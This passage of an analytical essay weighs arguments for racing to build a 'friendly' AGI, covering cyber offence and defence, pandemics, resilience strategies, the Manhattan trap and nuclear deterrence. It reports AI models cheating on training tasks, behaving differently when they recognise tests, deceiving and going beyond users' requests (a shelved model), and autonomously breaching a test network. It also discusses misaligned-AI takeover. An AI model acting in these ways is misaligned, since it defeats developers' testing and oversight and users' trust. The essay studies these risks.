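They describe the expected success of an attack as a function F(A, D), where A is what the attacker invests and D is what the defender invests. To measure the balance, they divide D by the smallest A that gives the attacker a chosen level of success. A higher ratio means an easier attack. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the ratio is 1/3. If the defender then doubles its spending to $2 million and the attacker needs $6 million, the ratio stays the same. If the attacker instead needs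 $10 million, the ratio falls to 1/5, and the extra spending has favoured defence.

In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, rising investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later. While both sides have little, extra resources help the attacker find and exploit gaps in the defence. Once the defender has covered nearly everything, few gaps remain. Their historical example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along part of its eastern border and that Germany went around in 1940. Cost was a significant reason France had not extended the line, so France would plausibly have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

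An example with invented numbers shows the same effect in software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds the same share of them, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use only the flaws that it finds but the defender misses.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Average number only the attacker finds | Chance that there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
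| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | almost 100% |
| 50% | 25 | almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

As both sides improve from 1% to 50%, the defender's position gets much worse. After that it gets better, but the defender is not reasonably safe until it has found nearly every flaw.

The example also suggests that a defender should aim to find as many of the flaws in its own software as possible, rather than to match the attacker. A defender that finds 90% of the flaws leaves nine open to an equally good attacker and ten open to a perfect one, so the attacker gains little from being better. If the defender finds 99%, even a perfect attacker has only one flaw to use on average.

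This holds only if the defender can find every kind of flaw with enough effort. If the attacker's AI can find a kind of flaw that the defender's AI cannot find at all, more scanning will not help, and the defender does need an AI of comparable power. New software also brings new flaws, so the defender can never finish finding them.

Some defences work against an attacker of any intelligence. In 2009 Australian researchers completed a mathematical proof that the core of an operating system called seL4 does exactly what its specification requires. A cleverer attacker cannot make a valid proof false, although it might find a gap in the specification or a weakness in the hardware. Such proofs took years of expert work and were too expensive for most software, but AI could make them much cheaper. Disconnecting a machine from the network also stops remote attacks on it, as long as nobody reconnects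 it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe thought missile defence was unlikely to follow the same pattern as software, but that defence against drone swarms might. They also expected AI to increase the number of software flaws that both sides could find, as happened in 2026.

### Defenders who patch first

In April 2026 Anthropic gave some defenders a head start. It had found that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws (Anthropic 2026). Instead of releasing the model generally, the company gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could secure important software before attackers had anything as good. The programme was called Project Glasswing.

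Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about fifty partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity by late May. Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, about 400 of them serious. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 6,202 serious flaws. Independent security firms checked a large subset of these and confirmed that 90.6% were real.

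With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser. A comparable scan of version 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4, had found less than a tenth as many. The two versions differ, but a defender with only the older model would probably have missed most of the flaws an attacker could find with the newer one. This suggests that defenders need models close to the attacker's in ability, although Mozilla did not need AGI or have to build the model itself.

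Repairing the flaws took longer than finding them. Anthropic wrote in May that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch what the model found. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, said that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data looked "fishy", and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. It also disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's 271 fixes are an exception to the complaint about patching, but Anthropic seems to have accepted that patching was the bottleneck. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a plan to shift its support steadily from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the repaired software into use.

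Software makers have since become faster at fixing flaws. In November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the fixes.

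Installing patches in a hurry can also cause problems. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), the Associated Press described outages that hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA within a week in November. The companies and the government said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

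*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes a September post in which Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, had warned of this kind of accident. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A defender's AI works on live systems, where a bad patch can stop the business as effectively as an attack, and it often has no clear way to tell whether it has made anything safer. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it. If Chismon is right, the defender would still be slower even if both sides had equally good AI. The NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, but Chismon says nobody should rely on autonomous defence yet.

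### What attackers did, and what they could do

The attacks seen in autumn 2026 were mostly unsophisticated. On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers were combining hacking tools such as Artex with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The agents were fast and thorough, and could take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. They were also noisy, so defenders could detect them fairly easily. Established good practice would have prevented "nearly everything" the agency had seen.

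A week later AISI published a result that makes this less reassuring. It had given leading models a simulated company network to attack, called Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. Two OpenAI models broke into it in every run they finished. Zero Energy had stronger controls than an earlier AISI network, The Last Ones, which was small and weakly defended, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that its builders had planted no weaknesses in it. In April Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, finishing all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

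| Model | Successful runs on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The figures are from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

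Several features of the test helped the attacker. AISI switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking by ordinary users, nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a configuration error gave them more initial access than the testers intended. A well-run company might notice an intruder within fifteen hours. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a separate test on real software and hardware, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any at the top level, Elite.

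The two British findings are compatible because the NCSC described attackers who used cheap tools against careless organisations, while AISI tested the best available models against a careful one. The November report does not show that ordinary good practice will be enough a year from now. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in cyber skills, attackers could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, with safeguards that are easy to remove, around mid-2027.

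Even so, the official response to the December result did not depend on matching the attacker's AI. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in AI has changed the risks for every organisation. The agency wants them to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If an attacker cannot reach a system, protecting it does not require a sophisticated defence. But patching within hours conflicts with Chismon's advice to have a person weigh each risky change, and most organisations will find it hard to do both.

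AISI's test cannot show whether a network needs a defending AI as capable as the attacker, because the test had no defenders of any kind. A better test would run the same attacking model against several networks, some defended by weaker models, some by equally capable ones, and some by people using ordinary alarms.

### Engineered pathogens

Biological attacks are harder to block than cyberattacks because people's immune systems can't be updated overnight, as software can. Rendall and colleagues mention the fear that AI could favour attackers by helping states or other groups invent new biological weapons. An attacker might need only one successful release, whereas defenders have to protect whole populations.

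An AI that designed vaccines faster might not save much time. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days after the virus's genome was published, drawing on years of earlier research. Western regulators did not authorise the first vaccines until December. Trials and manufacturing took most of those eleven months, and supplying the whole world took much longer. A very capable AI might also shorten these steps, or design vaccines that human scientists have so far failed to develop, such as one for HIV. But people would still have to test and manufacture the vaccine and give it to billions of others.

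Slowing the spread of a disease can help more than getting a vaccine sooner. If new infections double every week, they grow about 20,000-fold in the 100 days before a vaccine arrives. A vaccine that arrives 30 days sooner cuts this to about 1,000-fold. If masks, cleaner indoor air and early detection instead lengthen the doubling time to two weeks, infections grow only about 140-fold, even with the vaccine still arriving after 100 days. Masks and clean air also work against an airborne disease that nobody has identified yet.

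Biology therefore gives little support to the claim that only AI can counter AI. A hostile AI could make a biological attack easier, but a friendly AI of equal intelligence would struggle to make up for a shortage of masks and factories. A friendly AI might be most useful for preparing such defences in advance, and governments could start on many of them without it.

### Riding out a rival's lead

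Some strategists would put this kind of preparation ahead of winning the race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race to AGI is a serious danger to American security. They want the United States to make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled military capabilities as they change. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

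The idea draws on Cold War nuclear strategy, in which riding out an attack means surviving it and still being able to respond. Leaders who can do that don't need to launch their missiles at the first warning, which may be false. Similarly, a country that could survive a rival reaching AGI first would have less reason to skip safety tests or attack the rival's data centres. In terms of the RAND race model described earlier, resilience makes coming second less bad, which reduces the reward for racing.

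Resilience also alarms rivals less than a powerful AI would, since a hospital's backups don't threaten them. The military countermeasures in the Rideout strategy may be more threatening, since weapons that blunt a rival's attack can also make it safer for their owner to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay that opposes threats to sabotage rival projects, also relies on resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance.

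*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also from RAND, makes an economic case for resilience. Jackson expects accidents with AI to become routine as companies connect unpredictable agents to already complicated systems. A country's net gain from AI is then the total benefit minus the cost of these accidents, added up over many years. In an invented example, one country gains $100 billion a year from advanced AI and loses $60 billion to accidents and attacks, while another starts two years later, gains the same and loses only $30 billion. The latecomer is $80 billion behind when it starts but catches up in less than three years. Jackson's argument does not apply if the leader uses its head start to stop the latecomer.

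The same condition limits the Rideout strategy. A country can ride out attacks on its power grid, its banks and perhaps several of its weapons programmes at once, but it could not ride out a superintelligence that could permanently disarm it or that set out to kill everyone. Resilience therefore protects best against dangers that already exist or grow gradually, and least against the sudden intelligence explosion that people usually have in mind when they argue for building a friendly AGI first.

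A country needs AI of comparable power if the hostile system finds weaknesses that lesser systems cannot recognise, or acts too fast for people and simpler programs to respond. It would also need such an AI, and probably a stronger one, to use force to stop every other country from building its own. Most attacks seen so far met none of these conditions, and organisations could have stopped nearly all of them by installing updates, protecting their passwords and keys, and disconnecting machines that did not need to be online.

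A country that does need a capable model for its defence only needs access to one and does not have to build it. Mozilla used another company's AI to find its 271 flaws. Japan and West Germany relied on an ally's nuclear weapons instead of building their own, and a government could rely on an ally's AI in a similar way. It would then depend on that ally to keep supplying the model and to keep it nearly as capable as the best models attackers have.

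## Whether a friendly system can be built first, and friendly to whom

The fifth premise of the argument for a friendly AGI is that a responsible state or company can build a friendly system in time. For that to be true, the system has to do what its builders intend, and their intentions have to be good for the people it affects. A country that relies on AI for its defence has to trust both the system and whoever built it, whether that is an ally or its own government.

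### Why alignment is hard to confirm

Developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes training as "more an art than a science", closer to growing something than to building it. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat on its training tasks but left it ways to do so. Claude cheated, and in Amodei's account it then took itself to be a "bad person" and began to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by reversing the instruction, and now asks Claude to cheat whenever it can because this helps staff find faults in the tasks. Hardly anyone would have guessed that solution in advance, and Amodei suspects that training contains many more such traps.

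Tests of a finished model can miss these faults because the model may behave differently in tests than in use. When Anthropic's researchers altered the inner workings of one model so that it no longer treated a test as a test, it behaved worse. As an illustration, suppose that one new model in ten is dangerously misaligned, that safe models always pass, and that the test catches 80% of the dangerous ones. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models often recognise the test, so that it catches only 20% of them, the chance is about 8%, close to the 10% chance before testing.

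Researchers are also trying to look inside models. Amodei compares this to opening a watch that still keeps time and finding a worn part. Anthropic can identify tens of millions of patterns in Claude that correspond to ideas people understand, and it uses such methods to check new models for signs of deception. In principle, these methods could show what a model would do in a situation that nobody can stage, such as having the power to disarm a country. Amodei is hopeful about them but wants several independent safeguards as well.

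Amodei rejects the view that advanced AI will inevitably seek power. He argues that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from and do not single-mindedly pursue one goal. Other experts are more worried. Rendall and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Amodei also warns that companies train their systems in similar ways, so the same fault could appear in many of them. A friendly AI built to stop a rogue one might go wrong for the same reason.

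The builders of the atomic bomb did not face this problem. A bomb works the same way on a test range as over a city, so the success of the plutonium device in New Mexico in July 1945 was good evidence that the same design would work over Nagasaki. Their closest equivalent to a fear of losing control was that the first explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Arthur Compton, the physicist who had feared in 1942 that Germany was ahead, as saying it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. The physicists were able to calculate that the air would not sustain such a fire, but nobody knows how to do an equivalent calculation for a superintelligence.

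Keeping control of finished bombs was also simpler. The United States fitted many of its warheads with permissive action links, locks that make unauthorised use difficult. A lock is a reasonable safeguard here because a warhead cannot act to bypass it. Nuclear history is therefore of almost no use for alignment, and this is the clearest failure of the comparison between AI and the bomb.

### What developers found in 2026

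On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. The journalist Jasper Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that it was more prone to deception than OpenAI's earlier models. Alignment therefore does not improve automatically as models become more capable.

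The episode is encouraging in another way, since the tests found the problem and OpenAI gave up a launch because of it. Jackson credits OpenAI for this but thinks a private company should not be the one to decide. OpenAI also lost fairly little, because it had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, ready in November. A company that had to give up a year's work might choose differently.

In November, Anthropic was more reassuring about its own new model, rating the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. Such a rating is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and Amodei had reported in January that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, recognised when some of Anthropic's tests were tests. He wrote that if a misaligned model can behave well whenever it notices a test, testing before release becomes "much more uncertain".

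Some employees at the AI companies are less reassured, and Axios reported on their doubts in November. Their opinions are weaker evidence than test results, but they know about systems that outsiders have never seen.

Developers can evidently find and correct some misbehaviour in current models. The argument for a friendly AGI requires them to do the same for a system more capable than themselves, and to know they have succeeded before they give it control of a country's defence.

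Advocates of speed can reply that alignment research needs the most capable models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, give two reasons this might be true: findings about weak models may not hold for strong ones, and strong models can do some of the research themselves. A general slowdown might then delay safety work as much as everything else. This is a good reason to build and study capable models, but it does little to justify hurrying on to the next one, because studying each model takes time.

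### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs that make a race to superintelligence look necessary also make it extremely dangerous. They call this the Manhattan trap, after the wartime bomb project. The argument goes as follows:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons.
2. States understand this and care above all about their own survival.
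3. A rival that sees such a project nearing success therefore has a reason to attack it.
4. So large an advantage requires a sudden leap in ability, which leaves little time to work out how to control the system.
5. Whoever controls the system would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones.
6. A state that races therefore endangers the security and freedom it wants to protect.

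The case for racing depends on the first two steps of the argument, that whoever builds AGI first gains a decisive advantage and that rivals understand this. Without that advantage, coming second would be tolerable, and a rival that did not understand it would have no reason to race.

Some supporters of an American lead can avoid the trap by rejecting step 1. Bessent wants better models than China's partly because hackers already use Chinese ones, and that reason would hold even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept this distinction and do not object to a general technological lead. They argue against Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that the owners of superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over everyone else.

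In step 3, the most original part of the argument, Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a state might race without provoking an attack, and find a problem with each. Its rivals might not have grasped what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. It might keep the project secret, but a project of that size uses too much electricity and equipment to hide. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Spying does not help either, because if rivals can steal the leader's work, the lead disappears, and if they cannot, they have more reason to attack.

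The reply to the first possibility is too quick. A government that expects a rival to take two years to recognize the threat might race to finish before then. A rival that cares about survival would also be afraid to attack a country with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman answer that the rival might try a limited strike, with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and they cite a war game in which the players who fell behind regularly ended up in open conflict. But war games are weak evidence, because the players do not die if they misjudge the response.

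Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful that a preventive war would happen. They think officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either superpower attacking the other over work that looks harmless. This could change if one side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The danger of an attack may therefore be small for most of the race and greatest near the end, when the leader also has the least time to make its system safe.

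Part of step 4 is beyond dispute, since a system that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat its owner's. It is less clear how likely the owner is to lose control. Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on this, yet later conclude that the probability is high. Their argument supports only the claim that losing control is more likely with a sudden leap than with slow progress.

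They also concede that a frightened state might race even if it understands the danger. In their example, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and gives itself a 90% chance of controlling it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, because doing so lowers its risk from 20% to 10%.

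The example leaves out the other dangers in their own argument. Suppose that going ahead also brings an 8% chance of a disastrous war and a 5% chance that someone uses the system to seize power at home. The chance of avoiding all three disasters is 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.95, or about 79%, so the total risk is about 21% and stopping is slightly safer. But if the chance that China builds a superintelligence is 40%, going ahead is safer again. The trap is therefore a strong argument against racing only if the other country would probably hold back. The choice depends largely on what each government expects the other to do, as in the race game described earlier.

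Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could end in defeat, war or loss of control. The last two dangers also appear in the Manhattan trap. Defeat is easy to overlook, perhaps because people who recommend a race usually expect to win it. At most one side can win, and a country that persuades its rival to race may bring about its own defeat. Rendall and colleagues also describe how a race could cause a war that nobody planned. Governments might hand more nuclear decisions to AI to save time in a crisis, or enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy has already broken into their systems. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan and its chip factories.

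Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five kinds of AI catastrophe, and only one of them, a takeover by misaligned AI, requires a system that disobeys its users. The other four are preventive war, the use of an obedient AGI to dominate others, rapid changes that weaken one institution after another until society can no longer recover, and people handing over so many decisions to AI that they lose the ability to take them back. They stress that the five rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one still has to consider the others. If each independently had only a 4% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 18%.

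### Spending a lead on safety

Some people see the danger of misalignment as a reason to get ahead. Aschenbrenner argued that "a healthy lead" would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and put more work into alignment. Amodei has a similar plan, in which democratic countries would deny China chips and chipmaking equipment. This would hold China back for "a few years", and the democracies could spend that time building AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead.

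This is a serious reply, because a developer with no lead cannot be very cautious without falling behind. The lead it needs depends on how often it has to pause. Suppose each new generation of models needs three extra months of safety work, and four generations separate today's models from superintelligence. The developer would then need a lead of at least a year, and more if the finished system needs time to protect anyone. With the present lead of six to seven months, the follower would catch up during the safety work on the third generation. An intelligence explosion would make this worse, since a follower might get through several generations during a single three-month pause.

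The lead of a few years that Amodei describes would be enough in this example, but today's lead would not. He says that China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity. Its models are only months behind, partly because Chinese companies rent and smuggle chips they cannot make and distil American models. The United States would have to close all of these routes to turn its lead in chips into an equal lead in AI, and it has not managed to close any.

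A country's lead also differs from a company's lead. If OpenAI stops for three months, it may stay ahead of every Chinese developer and still fall behind Anthropic or Google. American companies can use the national lead for safety only if they all slow down together. Amodei recognises this and wants laws to govern the race between companies in democracies. His later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that outside experts test the most powerful models and that the government be able to block dangerous ones, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. This would also meet Jackson's objection that OpenAI should not have been the one to decide about GPT-6.1 Astra.

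Even a leader with enough time may not use it for safety. OpenAI once promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024 and had reportedly broken the promise, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that it has become more careful since. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner took for granted that China would not attack before the Americans finished, and that Washington would regard safety as an important goal once it was ahead.

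The companies themselves now say they want to go more slowly. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Amodei joined other industry leaders in calling for a slower pace and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In January, Amodei had called the idea of substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going. But he allowed for a slight slowdown even then, so he may not have changed his mind about how much is possible.

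### Amodei's case for arming democracies

If the United States builds a superintelligence that does exactly what its government intends, whether other people should welcome it depends on the government. Amodei thinks that democracies need powerful AI because autocracies will otherwise use it to dominate them. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat because it combines strong AI, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance system. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei's main remedy here is that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those "which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

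Amodei applies the rule to four uses of AI:

| Use of AI | Amodei's position |
|---|---|
| Mass surveillance of a country's own people | Never legitimate |
| Mass propaganda aimed at them | Never legitimate |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Acceptable against foreign enemies, with great caution. The later essay would ban them at home |
| Advice on military and political strategy | Acceptable, with close scrutiny |

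The rule would protect Americans from an American system but do little to reassure Chinese officials. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to "contain" autocracies, and their intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade" those autocracies from the inside. He also raises the possibility that autocracy will no longer be an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. In an earlier essay, which Katzke and Futerman quote, he hoped that military superiority would lead to an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official who read these passages could reasonably conclude that an AI loyal to Washington would be hostile to the Chinese state, however well its makers had aligned it.

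In his later essay, Amodei proposes that other countries could join the coalition and share its chips, defences and the economic benefits of AI if they met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. He hopes that the whole world will eventually join. The Chinese Communist Party would have to give up some of the tools it governs with, so it would probably see the offer as a demand to change its system of government.

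*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Amodei's argument about China in *The Adolescence of Technology* "strange", because he admits that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. Repression in China is terrible for its people, but it does not show that China would attack the United States. Autocracies are not necessarily aggressive, and democracies have started wars, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

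China has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, which is a fair objection to treating autocracy as proof of hostile plans. But it claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force, so the Taiwanese have good reason to fear a Chinese lead in AI. Past restraint by either China or the United States is also a weak guide to what it would do with a decisive strategic advantage from AGI, because no government has ever had an advantage that large.

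Other critics question Anthropic's motives. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that some accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, and others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Amodei lists AI companies among the threats, and admits that this is awkward because he runs one. He says that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. This prediction, like predictions of a race between countries, may come true partly because people act on it.

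### The danger of a seizure of power at home

A superintelligence could also threaten the democracy that built it, which is step 5 of the Manhattan trap. One company, one project leader or one part of the security services might control it. Katzke and Futerman argue that this small group would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, making a successful coup far more likely. Rendall and colleagues also warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States.

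Today, even a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and officials to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 200 people, each with a 98% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.98<sup>200</sup>, or about 2%. If AI does most of the work and the order needs only five people, the chance is about 90%. Real coups can survive a few refusals, and people often follow each other's lead, but the example shows why Amodei worries about having too few "fingers on the button".

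His later essay suggests that a court or legal panel might have an off switch for autonomous weapons, and that people facing legal action by the government should have a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's own. Katzke and Futerman want a superintelligence to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. But a system that can refuse orders is harder to test, because when it disobeys, its makers have to work out whether it has correctly refused to assist an abuse of power or has malfunctioned. A president who wants to abuse the system can also call its refusal a malfunction.

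Legislators and courts would need time to settle such rules, and they would have to know that the project existed. Katzke and Futerman say that a racing state would necessarily build its system quickly, in secret and without public input. That is probably too strong, since Congress could set limits on a project before it began. The Manhattan Project was secret, and Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission in 1946, after the war. Congress could safely wait because the bomb gave its owners very little power over other Americans. An obedient superintelligence might let a president read people's messages, arrest opponents and replace soldiers who refused an order, none of which a bomb could do. Congress would therefore have to set the limits before the system was finished.

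## Deterrence by retaliation and what a lead in AI could do to it

A country would not need to take these risks if its nuclear weapons already protected it from a rival's AI. The example of nuclear-armed North Korea suggests that they might. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet have little power to change its behaviour on matters it cares about.

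Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the winner of an AGI race will not rule the world if rivals can still retaliate. They also argue that if rivals cannot retaliate, the world becomes very dangerous whoever wins, partly because threatened states will take desperate measures to keep their weapons usable. But a government deciding whether to race would still care which country was about to lose its deterrent, so the case for racing is much stronger if AI can disarm a nuclear power.

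### What made mutual assured destruction hold

Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's armed forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Nuclear missiles made that unnecessary. James Fearon, in Perry World House and RAND's collection of papers, compares the change to replacing a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, with an auction, which the highest bidder wins. In a nuclear crisis, each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him, so he can outbid a much stronger enemy.

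Mutual assured destruction depended on four conditions. Enough weapons had to survive a surprise attack, so the United States spread its warheads among silos, bombers and submarines, while Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks. The victim had to know who had attacked, which was fairly easy because satellites can detect the heat of a launch and radar can track the missile. The damage from retaliation had to outweigh anything the attacker could gain. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single surviving submarine might be enough. Finally, leaders on both sides had to believe that the other three conditions held.

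Belief is the least dependable condition, because governments understand deterrence differently. Zatsepina (2026) writes in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that in Russian doctrine, deterrence is a continuous effort to influence an opponent in peace and war, by military and other means. Americans could therefore mistake a Russian warning for the start of an attack. Zatsepina argues that AI systems built on each side's own assumptions would make such mistakes more likely.

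AI poses the greatest threat to the survival of nuclear weapons kept for retaliation. An attacker might find and destroy them, block the order to fire, or shoot them down after launch.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and they make very little noise. They have even collided with each other underwater. AI could help find them by combining faint clues, such as the disturbance a steel hull causes in the local magnetic field and the slight wake a moving submarine can leave, which satellite radar may detect. Once another sensor had found a submarine, underwater drones could follow it.

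In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues in detail that this could work. Pimpale would add satellites that shine lasers into the sea, which in clear weather might reveal even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres. In *AI and International Security*, OpenAI's Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. The field would then make a century's progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol. In this scenario, which is not a forecast, a submarine could become obsolete before it entered service.

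Mobile launchers may be easier to find. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so software can learn to recognize them, and the United States probably collects more satellite images than its analysts can examine. A surprise attack would be easier in peacetime. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, points out that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their missile submarines in port. The attacker would have to search only for the few submarines at sea.

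The threatened countries would respond, often cheaply. They could cover roads with netting, build dummy trucks, drive the real ones faster and play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. They could also keep more submarines at sea, which costs money but needs no new technology. AI could help them too. The Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, suggests that underwater drones could imitate missile submarines. An article in the Texas National Security Review, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that even after a truck is found, it may move before a missile arrives.

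The Cold War partly supports both sides of this dispute. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. But according to Winter-Levy, it never tracked them well enough to destroy the whole Soviet deterrent. A lead in AI could give a country a similar temporary advantage, but if that advantage were only over submarines, the enemy would still have its other weapons.

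### Disabling command networks

A surviving weapon is useless if its crew never receives the order to fire. The American command network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries' bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to disable such a network, though also the hardest to assess.

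An intruder who delayed a country's response even briefly might give an attacker time to destroy more of its missiles in their silos. Pimpale estimates that missiles from a submarine near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while the country's leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a response.

This worry has grown since the British AI Security Institute reported that AI models had broken into its hardest test network. Nuclear networks should be harder to break into, because much of the equipment is not connected to the internet and different parts use different software and radio frequencies. An attacker also could not practice on the real network without risking discovery, and the victim might see an intrusion as the start of a nuclear war.

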